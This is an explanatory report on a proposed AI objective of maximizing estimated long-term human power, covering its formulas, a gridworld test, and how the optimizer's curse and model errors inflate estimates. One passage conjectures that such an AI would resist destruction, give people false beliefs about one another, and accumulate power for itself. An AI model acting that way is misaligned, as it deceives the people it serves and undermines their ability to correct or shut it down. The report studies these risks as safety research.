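# The optimizer's curse when an AI maximizes its own estimate of human power

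## An AI that acts on its own estimate of human power

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. This statistical effect, called the optimizer's curse, applies to a firm that funds the project with the best forecast and to a computer program that takes the action it scores highest.

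The optimizer's curse is relevant to a proposal from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some researchers want AI systems to choose actions by how much those actions increase or protect human power, meaning a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever goals the person actually has. Someone who is healthy, has savings and can come and go freely has more power than someone in a prison cell, and an observer can tell this without knowing what either of them wants. But power can't be measured directly the way temperature can, so an AI with this objective has to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong.

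In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, turned the idea into formulas and tried it in a small simulation. They rebuilt the formulas from explicit axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The two papers use different letters for nearly the same quantities, and this report uses the 2026 letters for both.

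### Why power and not a guessed utility function

A more familiar plan is to have the AI learn what people want and help them get it. Economists and AI researchers represent what a person wants as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. In an assistance game, the best-known form of this plan, the AI starts out unsure of the human's utility function and learns about it from the human's behavior. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes a true utility function exists and that observation can reveal it. People's goals change, and the same behavior fits many goals. A man who always takes the stairs may want exercise or be afraid of elevators.

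Heitzig and Potham's AI never forms a belief about which goal a person has. It does need to predict how people would act if they had a given goal, and what would result. Their working hypothesis is that an AI can be both useful and safe without knowing people's actual goals.

They also worry that automated decisions will gradually take control out of human hands, which an objective made of human power addresses directly. Another reason is that the probability of reaching a goal always lies between 0 and 1, while utilities have no natural scale, so one person with enormous utilities can outweigh everyone else in a sum. Their reasoning draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

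The plan still depends on assumptions about people, because someone has to supply a list of possible goals and a model of human behavior. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the AI would not have to study any particular person's wishes.

### From a world model to a score for each action

The AI starts from a world model, its internal model of how people behave and which states follow from which actions. The model lists what the AI and each human can do in each state and gives the probability of each possible next state. For the theory, Heitzig and Potham assume that the number of states is finite and that no earlier state can be reached again, so every course of events ends.

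The model represents people with a goal-conditioned policy, which gives the probabilities of a person's actions for each state and each goal the person might have. These people need not be perfectly rational. They can make mistakes, follow habits and social norms, or misjudge what others will do.

A goal is simply a set of states, such as all the states in which a certain door is open. The AI now computes the person's goal-attainment capability C for each goal. If the present state already satisfies the goal, C is 1. If events have ended without the goal, C is 0. In every other state,

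C(now) = γₕ × expected C(next state),

where γₕ is a discount factor slightly below 1. So C is the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal from here. If someone would get there in exactly three steps with probability 0.8, and γₕ is 0.99, then C is 0.8 × 0.99³, or about 0.78.

Individual power I combines one person's capabilities over all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so doubling the number of attainable goals adds one bit. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and expresses a preference for reliability. Heitzig and Potham favor ζ = 2. At that value, leaving aside any goal the present state already satisfies, two goals that the person can attain for certain add up to 2, which is one bit. Four goals with an even chance each add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1, which is zero bits. With ζ = 1, both cases would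 give one bit.

Heitzig and Potham prove that a short list of axioms forces this form, including the logarithm and the exponent, up to the choice of unit. One axiom is that adding an unattainable goal to the list of goals changes nothing. Another is that a person's power in two unrelated parts of life adds up. For C, they acknowledge that their axioms allow several formulas and that they chose the simplest.

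The next step combines everyone's individual power into the present aggregate power P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

with the sum running over people. The parameter ξ is the inequality aversion, and it sets how much extra weight the least powerful get. Let ξ be 1 and give two people 3 bits each; P is then 2. Shift one bit from one to the other, so that they have 2 and 4, and P drops to about 1.68. The formula gets much stricter near the bottom. If two people have one bit each and one of them loses that last bit, no gain for the other can make up for it, however large. With ξ = 3, gains for seven other people in the same position could not make up for it either. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may look extreme and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

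P describes a single moment. The long-term aggregate L covers the whole future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) × 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ].

Here t is the present, u runs over the present and all later moments, and E is the average over the possible futures in the world model. The term 2^(−ηP) is large when aggregate power is low, so one can read it as the amount of disempowerment at that moment. The formula adds up disempowerment along each possible future, with a discount γᵣ per step, and then averages over futures. The parameter η penalizes power that is uneven over time, and ρ penalizes uncertainty. Suppose only one future moment counts, η and ρ are both 1, and P is equally likely to be 0 or 4 bits. The mean is 2 bits, but L is only 0.91. With a guaranteed 2 bits, L would be 2.

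Finally, each action gets a score Q:

Q(action) = −log₂ E[2^(−L(next state))],

where the average runs over the states that the action might lead to, given how the model expects people to behave. The AI then picks an action at random with probability proportional to 2^(βQ). The degree of maximization β decides how strongly high scores attract it: at zero all actions are equally likely, and at infinity the AI always takes the top one. Heitzig and Potham want β finite, partly as a guard against actions that merely look empowering.

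The calculation is circular because what a person can attain depends on what the AI will do later, which in turn depends on scores built from what people can attain. Since no state in the model recurs, the AI can start from the final states, where nobody has any choices left, and work backward to the present. For models where states can recur, Heitzig and Potham could not show that there is only one solution, and they were unsure whether a learning algorithm would converge on any solution.

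### What the score rewards

The 2026 paper applies the formulas to a small case. A person wants the AI to do either A or B and, at every step, has a 10% chance of giving the wrong order. The AI decides how many times to ask for confirmation before it obeys. If it obeys at once, the person's capability for either goal is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. If it asks once, it catches most mistakes, and capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers capability slightly, because the added delay reduces it more than the extra check raises it. So the AI tends to ask once, even though it has no explicit rule to ask.

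Heitzig and Potham derive or conjecture many other behaviors in the same way. The AI would commit in advance to certain reactions, because people plan better around a predictable machine. It would usually let people pause it but keep them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another when those beliefs make them cooperate, and it might gather more power for itself than it passes on. They leave open whether these last two effects are faults. An AI with a flawless world model would still produce them, because the formulas reward them, so they are not estimation errors.

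### How the measure differs from empowerment

Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues introduced an older measure, called empowerment, in 2005. Empowerment is defined without reference to goals, as the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow, meaning the most information, in bits, that the actions could transmit to those states.

That omission can lead an assistant to pick a policy under which the person can attain none of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a person might have any of four goals and has three time steps to act. Under the first policy, the assistant makes a board of seven switches respond to the person, but every route to the four goals stays blocked. The person can flip one switch or none at each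 step, which allows 8³ different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the second policy, the switches are dead, but the person can attain any of the four goals with certainty. This allows only 13 different histories, or 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment picks the first policy. Individual power ranks the second policy higher, at 2 bits, because the person's capabilities under the first sum to zero.

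Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built that case to make the two measures disagree, so they also sampled 50,000 states at random, in one-step worlds where every outcome is a possible goal. The average rank correlation between empowerment and a quantity that rises with individual power was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So the choice of measure affects which states look best even in worlds that weren't designed to make the measures disagree.

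Empowerment also assumes that people use their options ideally, while individual power (I) depends on what the model expects them to do. When an AI decides how many options to offer someone, each further option raises empowerment, but individual power peaks and then falls because a person who sometimes chooses badly will make more mistakes with a long list. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, individual power is highest at about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With ζ = 2, that is about 19 options when b = 3 and 6 when b = 2. Individual power is more realistic than empowerment, but it also requires the AI to estimate b, which it may get wrong.

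Most work on empowering assistants has dealt with a single user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander, who acts in the same environment but whom the assistant does not serve, and counts the bystander as disempowered if they end up with less empowerment than under a reference policy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of computer-generated environments. P is meant to solve this problem by summing over everybody.

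### The gridworld experiment

The 2025 paper contains the only experiment with an AI that pursues the Heitzig–Potham objective. A robot and a human share a small grid of cells. The human wants to reach a green square but is behind a locked door that only the robot can open, and the key is elsewhere. The robot has no information about which cell the human wants to reach, and it treats every open cell as a possible goal.

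Learning went in two phases. The simulated human first learned how to head for each possible cell, which gave the robot its model of human behavior. Then the robot learned which of its own actions led to high long-term human power. Both used tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a separate number for every combination of situation and action and corrects that number after each try. Heitzig and Potham raised β during training, from 1 according to the main text and from 0.1 according to the supplement, up to a final 5. The full settings show what each parameter does:

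| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | Value in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| γₕ | Goals that take long to reach count for more | 0.99 |
| ζ | Reliable goals count for more than uncertain ones | 2 |
| ξ | The least powerful people get more protection | 1 |
| γᵣ | Power in the far future counts for more | 0.99 |
| η | Ups and downs of aggregate power over time cost more | 1.1 |
| ρ | Uncertainty about the future costs more | 1 (implied by the 2025 formulas) |
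| β | High-scoring actions become more likely | 5 |

In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, went to the door, unlocked it and then stepped aside so that the human could get through. A robot standing in the doorway blocks the human just as well as a lock does, and the robot learned to get out of the way from the objective alone.

The experiment is good, though small, evidence that the objective can produce help without any guess at the human's goal. It provides almost no evidence about errors at larger scale. The robot trained in the same small world where it later acted, and it could revisit situations until the values in its table were roughly accurate. The human was a program whose behavior the robot had stored. There was only one human, so the experiment did not test aggregation across people. The right plan also scored far above the alternatives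 because opening the door made a whole set of cells reachable, and only a large error could have hidden that advantage. Heitzig and Potham report what the robot did, but they do not compare its estimates of human power with the true values, or its behavior at different final values of β.

In a realistic setting, there are too many states to visit, so the AI has to generalize from those it has seen, and it has no ready-made model of real people. Heitzig and Potham describe a version with neural networks for such settings but give no results for it. In the 2026 paper they announce a companion paper on scalable estimation and empirical tests, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing to a later test is a simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, in which no agent acts. They computed each measure from the exact probabilities, which an AI in the real world would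 not have. They also point out that their results hold for the actual human only as far as the model of the human is accurate, and they do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

### Estimated power and actual power

The AI computes every quantity in the chain from C to Q from its world model. It has no way to measure a person's power after the fact, and since the person will never pursue most of the goals in the sum, the AI will never observe whether they could have attained them.

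The confirmation example illustrates how far estimated power can differ from true power. Suppose people slip 10% of the time, but the AI's world model sets the rate at 1%. The AI then estimates a capability of 0.980 for obeying at once and 0.9796 for asking back once, so it slightly favors obeying at once. The true values are 0.89 and 0.96. The AI leans toward the worse action and overrates it by 0.09, and its calculation shows no sign of the error because it ranks actions only by estimated power.

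## Why the action with the highest estimate disappoints

In the confirmation example, the AI overrated an action because one number in its world model was wrong in a particular direction. Errors with no consistent direction also lead an AI to overrate the actions it chooses. An AI that overestimates human power as often as it underestimates it still chooses the actions with the highest estimates, and too many of those are overestimates. The errors therefore don't cancel out over many decisions.

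Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They describe an executive who reads a competent, unbiased analysis recommending an investment and still feels skeptical, and they show that the executive has good reason for that skepticism.

### Definition and proof

Suppose each of several options has a true value μ, which an analysis with unlimited time and money would find, and an estimate V. Suppose also that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that V averages to μ over all the errors the analysis could have made. Call the option with the highest estimate "top". Someone who picks it expects V(top) but gets μ(top), so the disappointment is V(top) − μ(top). The optimizer's curse is that the average of this difference, the expected disappointment, is never negative and is usually positive.

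The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out as follows:

V(top) − μ(top) ≥ V(top) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best).

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the top one. The last difference averages zero because which option is best doesn't depend on the errors, so the first difference must average zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the best option always has the highest estimate, or ties for it. The errors don't have to be normal, equal in size or independent.

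On average, the top estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best option. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive this in *Valuing Winners* from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. An AI that relies on its top estimate will therefore tend to expect more than any of its actions could achieve.

Here, "unbiased" means that actions truly worth 1 bit get estimates that average 1 bit. Actions with an estimate of 3 bits may still not be worth 3 bits on average. If actions were worth their estimates on average, given everything the AI had calculated, there would be no curse. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to give estimates this property by combining them with prior expectations.

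### How large the disappointment is

On Heitzig and Potham's scale, one more bit means twice as many attainable goals. Suppose an AI serves one person and has three actions, none of which would change that person's power. Its estimate of each action's effect has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one bit. Smith and Winkler calculated that the highest of three such estimates averages 0.85 bits. At that average, the AI expects the action it chooses to give the person about 1.8 times as many attainable goals, although the action would leave the number unchanged.

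The overestimate grows with the number of actions compared. With 10 actions whose true gain is zero, the highest estimate averages 1.54 bits, or 2.9 times as many goals. With 100 such actions, it averages 2.51 bits, or 5.7 times as many.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a current general statement of the effect, as part of a model of how biased and noisy judgments pass through hiring panels, grant committees and AI leaderboards. For equally good options with independent normal errors of the same size,

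expected disappointment = σ × m(N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m(N) is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Halving the errors halves the disappointment. The number of options matters much less once it is large, since going from 10 to 100 adds only about one σ. An AI that picks one of ten actions at each of six steps has a million possible plans, and m for a million is still only about 4.9. This slow growth depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. With heavy-tailed errors, the top estimate can climb much faster.

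A million plans won't have a million independent errors, though, because plans that share steps also share mistakes. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlation using two equally good options, each of which the analysis is equally likely to overrate or underrate by a fixed amount. Let that amount be one bit. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75% of cases, and the chosen option is overrated by half a bit on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the average disappointment is zero. If they are always wrong in opposite directions, the chosen option is overrated by a full bit every time.

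If the errors are normal and have the same correlation r between every pair of options, the expected disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. An AI that misjudges how quickly someone learns will misjudge all its training plans for that person in the same direction, which changes their ranking little. When plans compete, the errors can go in opposite directions. For example, an AI that overestimates how much someone will travel by train overrates a plan to improve the railway and underrates a plan to improve the roads.

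Correlation has a different effect when an AI averages several estimates of the same action, because it limits how much error the averaging removes. Arbuzov calculates this effect for a leaderboard of 20 equally good AI models scored by a jury. A single judge overrates the winner by 2.09 units on average. Ten judges reduce this to 0.66 if their tastes are independent, but only to 1.07 if their tastes are correlated at 0.9, and adding more such judges never brings it below 0.89. An AI that averaged ten world models trained on the same data would have the same problem, since averaging can't remove a mistake that all ten make about an action.

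The disappointment also shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler studied three options whose true values lie an equal distance apart, again with errors of standard deviation one. Their original figures were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, which a consultant, Tim Nieman, brought to their attention. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to* the paper contains the right ones:

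| True values (bits) | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| −0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| −3, 0, 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the options lie two standard deviations apart, the choice is right 92% of the time, but the curse is still a fifth of a standard deviation. The original figures, which still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes, understate the problem by suggesting that the curse has practically vanished at that distance.

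In Arbuzov's version, the true values also vary at random. If λ is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from true differences, the expected disappointment is σ × √(1 − λ) × m(N). If the errors and true effects of ten actions both have a standard deviation of one bit, λ is 0.5. The top estimate then averages 2.18 bits, and the action yields 1.09 on average, half the estimate. If the true effects instead have a standard deviation of three bits, the top estimate averages 4.87 bits and the action yields 4.38.

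The robot in the gridworld had an easy choice of this sort, but an AI that has already made the obvious improvements to someone's life has a harder one. Its remaining actions may all be worth about the same, in which case most of the difference between its estimates is error.

### Disappointment without a wrong choice

When all three actions are worthless, the AI overestimates what it will achieve, but it hasn't chosen wrongly, because no other action was better. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describing the curse as an overly optimistic valuation that doesn't imply the decisions are bad.

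Berman and colleagues make the distinction exact. They study companies that test several versions of a product on customers and adopt the winner. Regret, in their terms, is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" for disappointment, which invites confusion.) They then show that

disappointment = [V(top) − μ(best)] + regret.

Suppose two actions have true values of 2 bits and 1 bit, and the AI estimates them at 1.5 and 2.5 bits. It takes the second and gets 1 bit instead of the estimated 2.5, so the disappointment is 1.5 bits. Of this, 1 bit is regret, because the first action would have given 2 bits. The other half bit is the amount by which the AI's highest estimate exceeded the true value of the better action.

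A correction can remove the disappointment without reducing the regret. In the case of three worthless actions, an AI could subtract 0.85 bits from every estimate. Its forecasts for the chosen action would then be right on average, but it would choose the same actions as before. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues also find that forecasting and choosing call for different methods. When the versions are similar, the best forecast of the winner's performance comes from cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to pick the winner and to measure it. For deciding which version to adopt, they recommend taking the one with the highest average.

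Choosing the action with the highest estimate is sound when the estimates are about equally precise and nothing known in advance favors one option over another. A higher estimate is then always a sign of a higher true value, so the top-ranked action is the best choice, even though its true value will probably be lower than its estimate.

Picking the action with the highest estimate stops being sound when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbuzov calculates how often each of ten estimates of the same quantity comes out highest when their standard deviations range from 0.2 to 1.1. The noisiest is highest 20.5% of the time and the most precise 0.85%, compared with 10% each if precision made no difference. The highest estimate is too high by 0.30 on average when it is the most precise one and by 1.41 when it is the noisiest. The same calculation applies to ten equally good actions,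 so an AI that picks the highest estimate will mostly pick one of the actions it knows least about.

A reader's comment under Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example where this leads to a plainly wrong choice. You can choose one of ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. The first box is labeled 50, with almost no error. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and the error on each is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The box labeled 60 looks best, but all nine contain 45 coins, so choosing it gets you about five fewer coins than choosing the first box.

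For an AI, the option with almost no error will often be to do nothing. Arbuzov points out that, among ten estimates of the same quantity, a perfect one comes out highest only when the other nine are all too low, which happens once in 512 times. So an AI with nine worthless actions, and the correct belief that doing nothing has no effect, will almost always choose to act. Even if each of the nine actions reduces the person's power by half a bit, at least one will look better than doing nothing in 96% of cases, assuming the errors are independent with a standard deviation of one bit. Here excessive optimism about the top action does lead to a wrong choice, because the AI compares an inflated estimate with an accurate one.

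### A familiar action, a novel action and no action

The following example has three actions that affect one person. Action A is familiar, such as repairing the person's car. Action B is novel, such as reorganizing local transport in a way nobody has tried. Action C is to do nothing. The figures are changes in the person's power compared with doing nothing, and "Error" is the standard deviation of a normally distributed, unbiased error.

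| Action | Estimate | Error | Attainable goals compared with now, one standard deviation either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | +2 bits | 0.5 bits | 2.8 to 5.7 times as many |
| B (novel) | +3 bits | 3 bits | the same number to 64 times as many |
| C (nothing) | 0 bits | none | the same number |

Plain maximization selects B because 3 is more than 2, without accounting for the errors in the estimates. If the true value of each action were two standard deviations below its estimate, B would leave the person able to attain an eighth as many goals as they can now, while A would still double the number.

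Whether B is the better choice depends on how plausible large effects were beforehand, which the table leaves out. If gains and losses of every size had been equally plausible, B would be worth 3 bits on average and would be the better bet for an AI that cares only about average bits. But few actions multiply what a person can attain by eight. If most untried actions do roughly nothing, B's estimate is weak evidence, because an action with no effect and an error of 3 bits would get an estimate of 3 or more about one time in six. With A's smaller error, the chance that an action with no effect would get an estimate of 2 or more is about 1 in 30,000.

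The AI also becomes less likely to choose the familiar action as it considers more untested ones, even if they are all worthless. Suppose it considers ten actions that have no effect, and its estimates of them are as unreliable as its estimate of B. Each action has a 25% chance of looking better than A. The chance that at least one does is about 95%, and the highest of the ten estimates averages 4.6 bits.

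### Auctions, regression to the mean and ordinary bias

People often mention the optimizer's curse together with the winner's curse, which three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described in 1971. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains it using companies that bid for the right to drill on the same land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, and their experts' estimates are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the oil. It may pay more than the land is worth, or make a smaller profit than it expected.

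In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, while in the optimizer's curse one decision maker estimates the value of many options. Arbuzov covers both with the same rule, since the highest of several noisy estimates is selected in either case. A bidder can protect itself by bidding well below its own estimate, at the risk of losing the auction, but this defense doesn't work for an AI choosing an action. The AI has no rivals and pays no price, and lowering all its estimates by the same amount doesn't change which action it takes.

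*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) classes the optimizer's curse as an instance of regression to the mean. When a measurement is partly luck, extreme results tend to lie further from the average than the true values behind them. This happens at both ends of a ranking, whether or not anyone chooses from it. The actions with the lowest estimates tend to be better than they look, so an AI that always takes the top action will also pass over some good ones because it has underrated them.

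Ordinary bias is error that doesn't average out even before anyone selects among the estimates, like that of a scale that always reads a kilogram too high. The optimizer's curse occurs without this bias, so it is easy to miss in testing. An inspector who knew the true effects of actions might check a random sample of an AI's estimates and find them right on average. If the inspector checked only the actions the AI had chosen, the estimates would be too high on average.

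The two can also occur together. A bias that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect the choice, but if the AI overrates one type of action more than others, it will choose that type more often. Estimates that are too low on average don't reliably prevent disappointment either. Thaler reports an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects worth $8 each. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

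The error doesn't average out over many decisions. Gelman and two colleagues studied decision trees in which someone faces one of many situations and takes whichever of two options has the higher estimate. The tree's estimated value is the average of the chosen options' estimates. Averaging removes errors that are as often positive as negative, but each choice adds an overestimate. If the two options are always equally good and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of one bit, the tree's estimated value is 0.56 bits too high, however many situations the tree contains.

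The same problem occurs in other fields. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model performs better on the data used to fit it than on new data. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) lists several independent rediscoveries of the bias and notes that it can produce poor policies in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. If an AI values each future state by its estimate for the action it would choose there, it adds another overestimate at every step of its plan.

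## How errors arise and grow inside a measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham's AI calculates human power from five inputs: the probabilities that one state will follow another, the goals people might have, a model of how people behave, a forecast of the AI's own later behavior, and the list of people whose power counts. A mistake in any of these can cause an error in an action's estimate, and the formulas shrink some mistakes and enlarge others.

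An AI's estimate of human power can contain model errors and measure errors. A model error is a wrong prediction of how an action affects people's power as the formula defines it, such as when the AI believes that someone can get to a town that no road reaches. A measure error is a gap between the formula and the power people actually care about. Better predictions reduce model error, but even perfect predictions would leave any measure error that the designers built into the formula.

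Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the world model, its level of detail and the choice of goals could all produce convenient but inaccurate models, and so "wishful thinking", especially about human behavior. They don't calculate how large such errors might be, but their formulas can be used to do so. The numerical examples below apply those formulas to invented situations, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

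### Small mistakes over many steps

Goal-attainment capability (C) multiplies the chances of success at each step toward a goal. Suppose every goal on a person's list takes ten steps, and each step succeeds with probability 0.9, but the world model uses 0.95. Ignoring discounting, the true capability for each goal is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the estimate is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Individual power (I) squares each capability before adding them up, so the estimate of I is 1.56 bits too high, which means the AI overestimates the number of goals the person can attain by a factor of almost three.

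For a true step probability p, an estimate p̂ and n steps, the error in bits is

ζ × n × log₂(p̂/p).

The error grows in proportion to the length of the plan. With one step, the same mistake adds only 0.16 bits, so a test on short tasks could easily miss it. Mistakes that vary in direction from step to step partly cancel, but if a model's estimates are slightly too optimistic at every step, the errors add up.

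The AI's forecast of its own behavior enters C in the same way, because people may be able to attain some goals only while the AI keeps helping. Suppose one action lets a person attain eight goals, each of which needs the AI's help for 20 steps, and another teaches the person to attain four goals alone. The AI scores the first action at 3 bits and the second at 2 bits. But if the AI has a 2% chance of breaking down for good at each step, which its world model leaves out, the first action is worth only 1.83 bits. The AI then chooses the first action and makes the person dependent on it, when teaching them would have been better.

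Heitzig and Potham suggest adding such a breakdown rate to the world model, together with a small chance that the AI becomes corrupt and works against human power. This should discourage plans that make people rely on the AI too much. Someone still has to choose the rates, and a rate that is too low leaves part of the error in place.

### People who choose better in the model than in life

When an AI decides how many options to offer someone, a wrong value of b, the reliability of the person's choices, can leave them with less power than they could have had. If the AI believes that b is 3, it will offer 19 options and expect the person to have 2.4 bits of power. If b is really 2, the person will have 0.69 bits, which is 1.7 fewer than the AI expected. Six options would have given them 1.09 bits, so 0.4 bits of the shortfall is power they could have had.

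Some assumptions about people are unrealistic on purpose. In the 2025 version, the people in the world model plan as if the AI will do the worst thing its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, and they state that they were not aiming for realism. If people trust the AI, the model underestimates how well they would manage without a commitment, so the AI overestimates the benefit of making one.

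The language models that Heitzig and Potham hope to use may not predict people well. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked it to answer new questions as that person would. Over 19 studies with 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged 0.20. The simulations scored 0.748 for accuracy, on a scale where random answers scored 0.629 and 1 was perfect. The model scored 0.734 without any information about the person.

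The simulations were also too rational. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge where the real people did not, and they lacked some well-known quirks of human choice, such as a preference for the middle option. An AI that modeled people this way would expect them to use their options better than they do, which is the mistake in the 19-option case. However, Peng and colleagues tested survey answers, not how people pursue a goal over many steps. Several other models they tried, up to Gemini 3 Pro, did little better, but stronger models have appeared since.

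### Goals that nobody can reach

Suppose a person can attain exactly one goal, which the present state already satisfies, so their power is 0 bits. The list contains 999 other goals, all out of reach, and the world model assigns each a capability of 0.05. Each squared capability adds 0.0025 to the sum, but together they add about 2.5, which raises the estimate of individual power to 1.8 bits. The AI concludes that this person has about 3.5 attainable goals, although no single capability is wrong by more than 0.05.

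A larger exponent ζ reduces the problem, lowering the estimate from 5.7 bits at ζ = 1 to 0.17 bits at ζ = 3. But it also enlarges the errors that build up over many steps. The ten-step error of 1.56 bits becomes 2.34 bits at ζ = 3, so no value of ζ protects against both.

Errors about unreachable goals can't cancel, because a probability can't be below zero and the AI can therefore only overestimate it. For goals that people can sometimes attain, the errors in C may well cancel, but squaring the estimates of C still pushes the estimate of power up. Suppose a person has one goal they are certain to attain and 100 goals they could attain with probability 0.1 each. The squared probabilities sum to 2, so the person's true power is 1 bit. If the AI estimates C at 0 for half of the 100 goals and 0.2 for the other half, its estimates are right on average, but the sum rises to 3 and the power to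 1.58 bits. So even an AI with unbiased estimates of capability overestimates individual power, before it has compared any actions.

The list of goals can also distort the score even when every probability is right. This is measure error. Heitzig and Potham point out that a list may contain many more variants of some goals than of others. If a list has one entry for good health and 16 for owning a car, one for each color, an action that guarantees health raises a person's score from 0 bits to 1, while an action that guarantees a car in any color raises it from 0 to 4.1. People who care more about their health than about the color of their car would rank these actions the other way round.

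As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham consider treating every state of the world model as a possible goal instead of keeping a separate list of goals. Measured power then depends on how finely the model divides the world. If a programmer splits one attainable outcome into four versions that the person can choose between, that outcome's contribution to the sum rises from 1 to 4. If chance picks among the four with equal probability, the contribution falls to 0.25. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham had avoided single-state goals partly because they cause problems when someone refines the model.

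### Errors about the least powerful

Because of inequality aversion, an error about someone with little power affects P more. For example, an error about a person with 1 bit of power changes P more than an equal error about a person with 5 bits.

| Estimated power (bits) | Estimate of P | Change from the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 (both correct) | 0.91 | none |
| 1 and 8 (stronger person overrated by 3) | 0.99 | +0.08 |
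| 4 and 5 (weaker person overrated by 3) | 3.42 | +2.50 |
| 3 and 3 (both taken for average) | 2.00 | +1.09 |

A 3-bit overestimate for the weaker person changes P about 33 times as much as the same overestimate for the stronger person, because the weaker person has 94% of the weight in the sum. With ξ = 3, that share is over 99.9%, and errors about the stronger person hardly affect P.

Inequality aversion discourages concentrated power, since an AI with correct estimates would assign little value to raising the stronger person's power from 5 bits to 8. But the same weighting makes the AI's choice depend mainly on its estimate of the weaker person's power. If it wrongly estimates that an action will raise that power by 3 bits, correct estimates about other people can rarely outweigh the error.

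In a large population, an error about one person matters little, but an error about a whole group matters a lot. If 10% of people have 1 bit of power and the rest have 5, the 10% get 64% of the weight in P. The long-term aggregate L weights moments as P weights people, with lower values counting more. Suppose there is no discounting, η and ρ are 1, and P is 3 bits at nine moments and 0 at a tenth. If a forecast wrongly puts the tenth moment at 3 bits too, L is 0.77 bits too high. Overrating one of the other moments by 3 bits instead raises L by only 0.08 bits.

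This matters more because the available evidence suggests that an AI models the least powerful people no more accurately than others. Peng and colleagues found that the simulations tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Their participants all lived in the United States, and income and education are only rough signs of power. Lower accuracy could also produce underestimates as easily as overestimates.

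A second finding suggests the direction of the errors. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the simulated answers varied less than the real ones, which means the language model made people too similar. If an AI's estimates of power had the same fault, it would overrate the weak and underrate the strong. In the last row of the table, the AI estimates that both people have average power, and P comes out more than one bit too high. One more bit actually raises P by 0.92 if it goes to the weaker person and by 0.04 if it goes to the stronger, but the AI rates the two gains equally and so has no reason to help the weaker person first.

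### People missing from the model

An AI can't protect someone who isn't in its model. Adding a third person with 0 bits to the pair with 1 and 5 bits lowers P from 0.91 to −0.61, but a model that omits the third person still gives 0.91.

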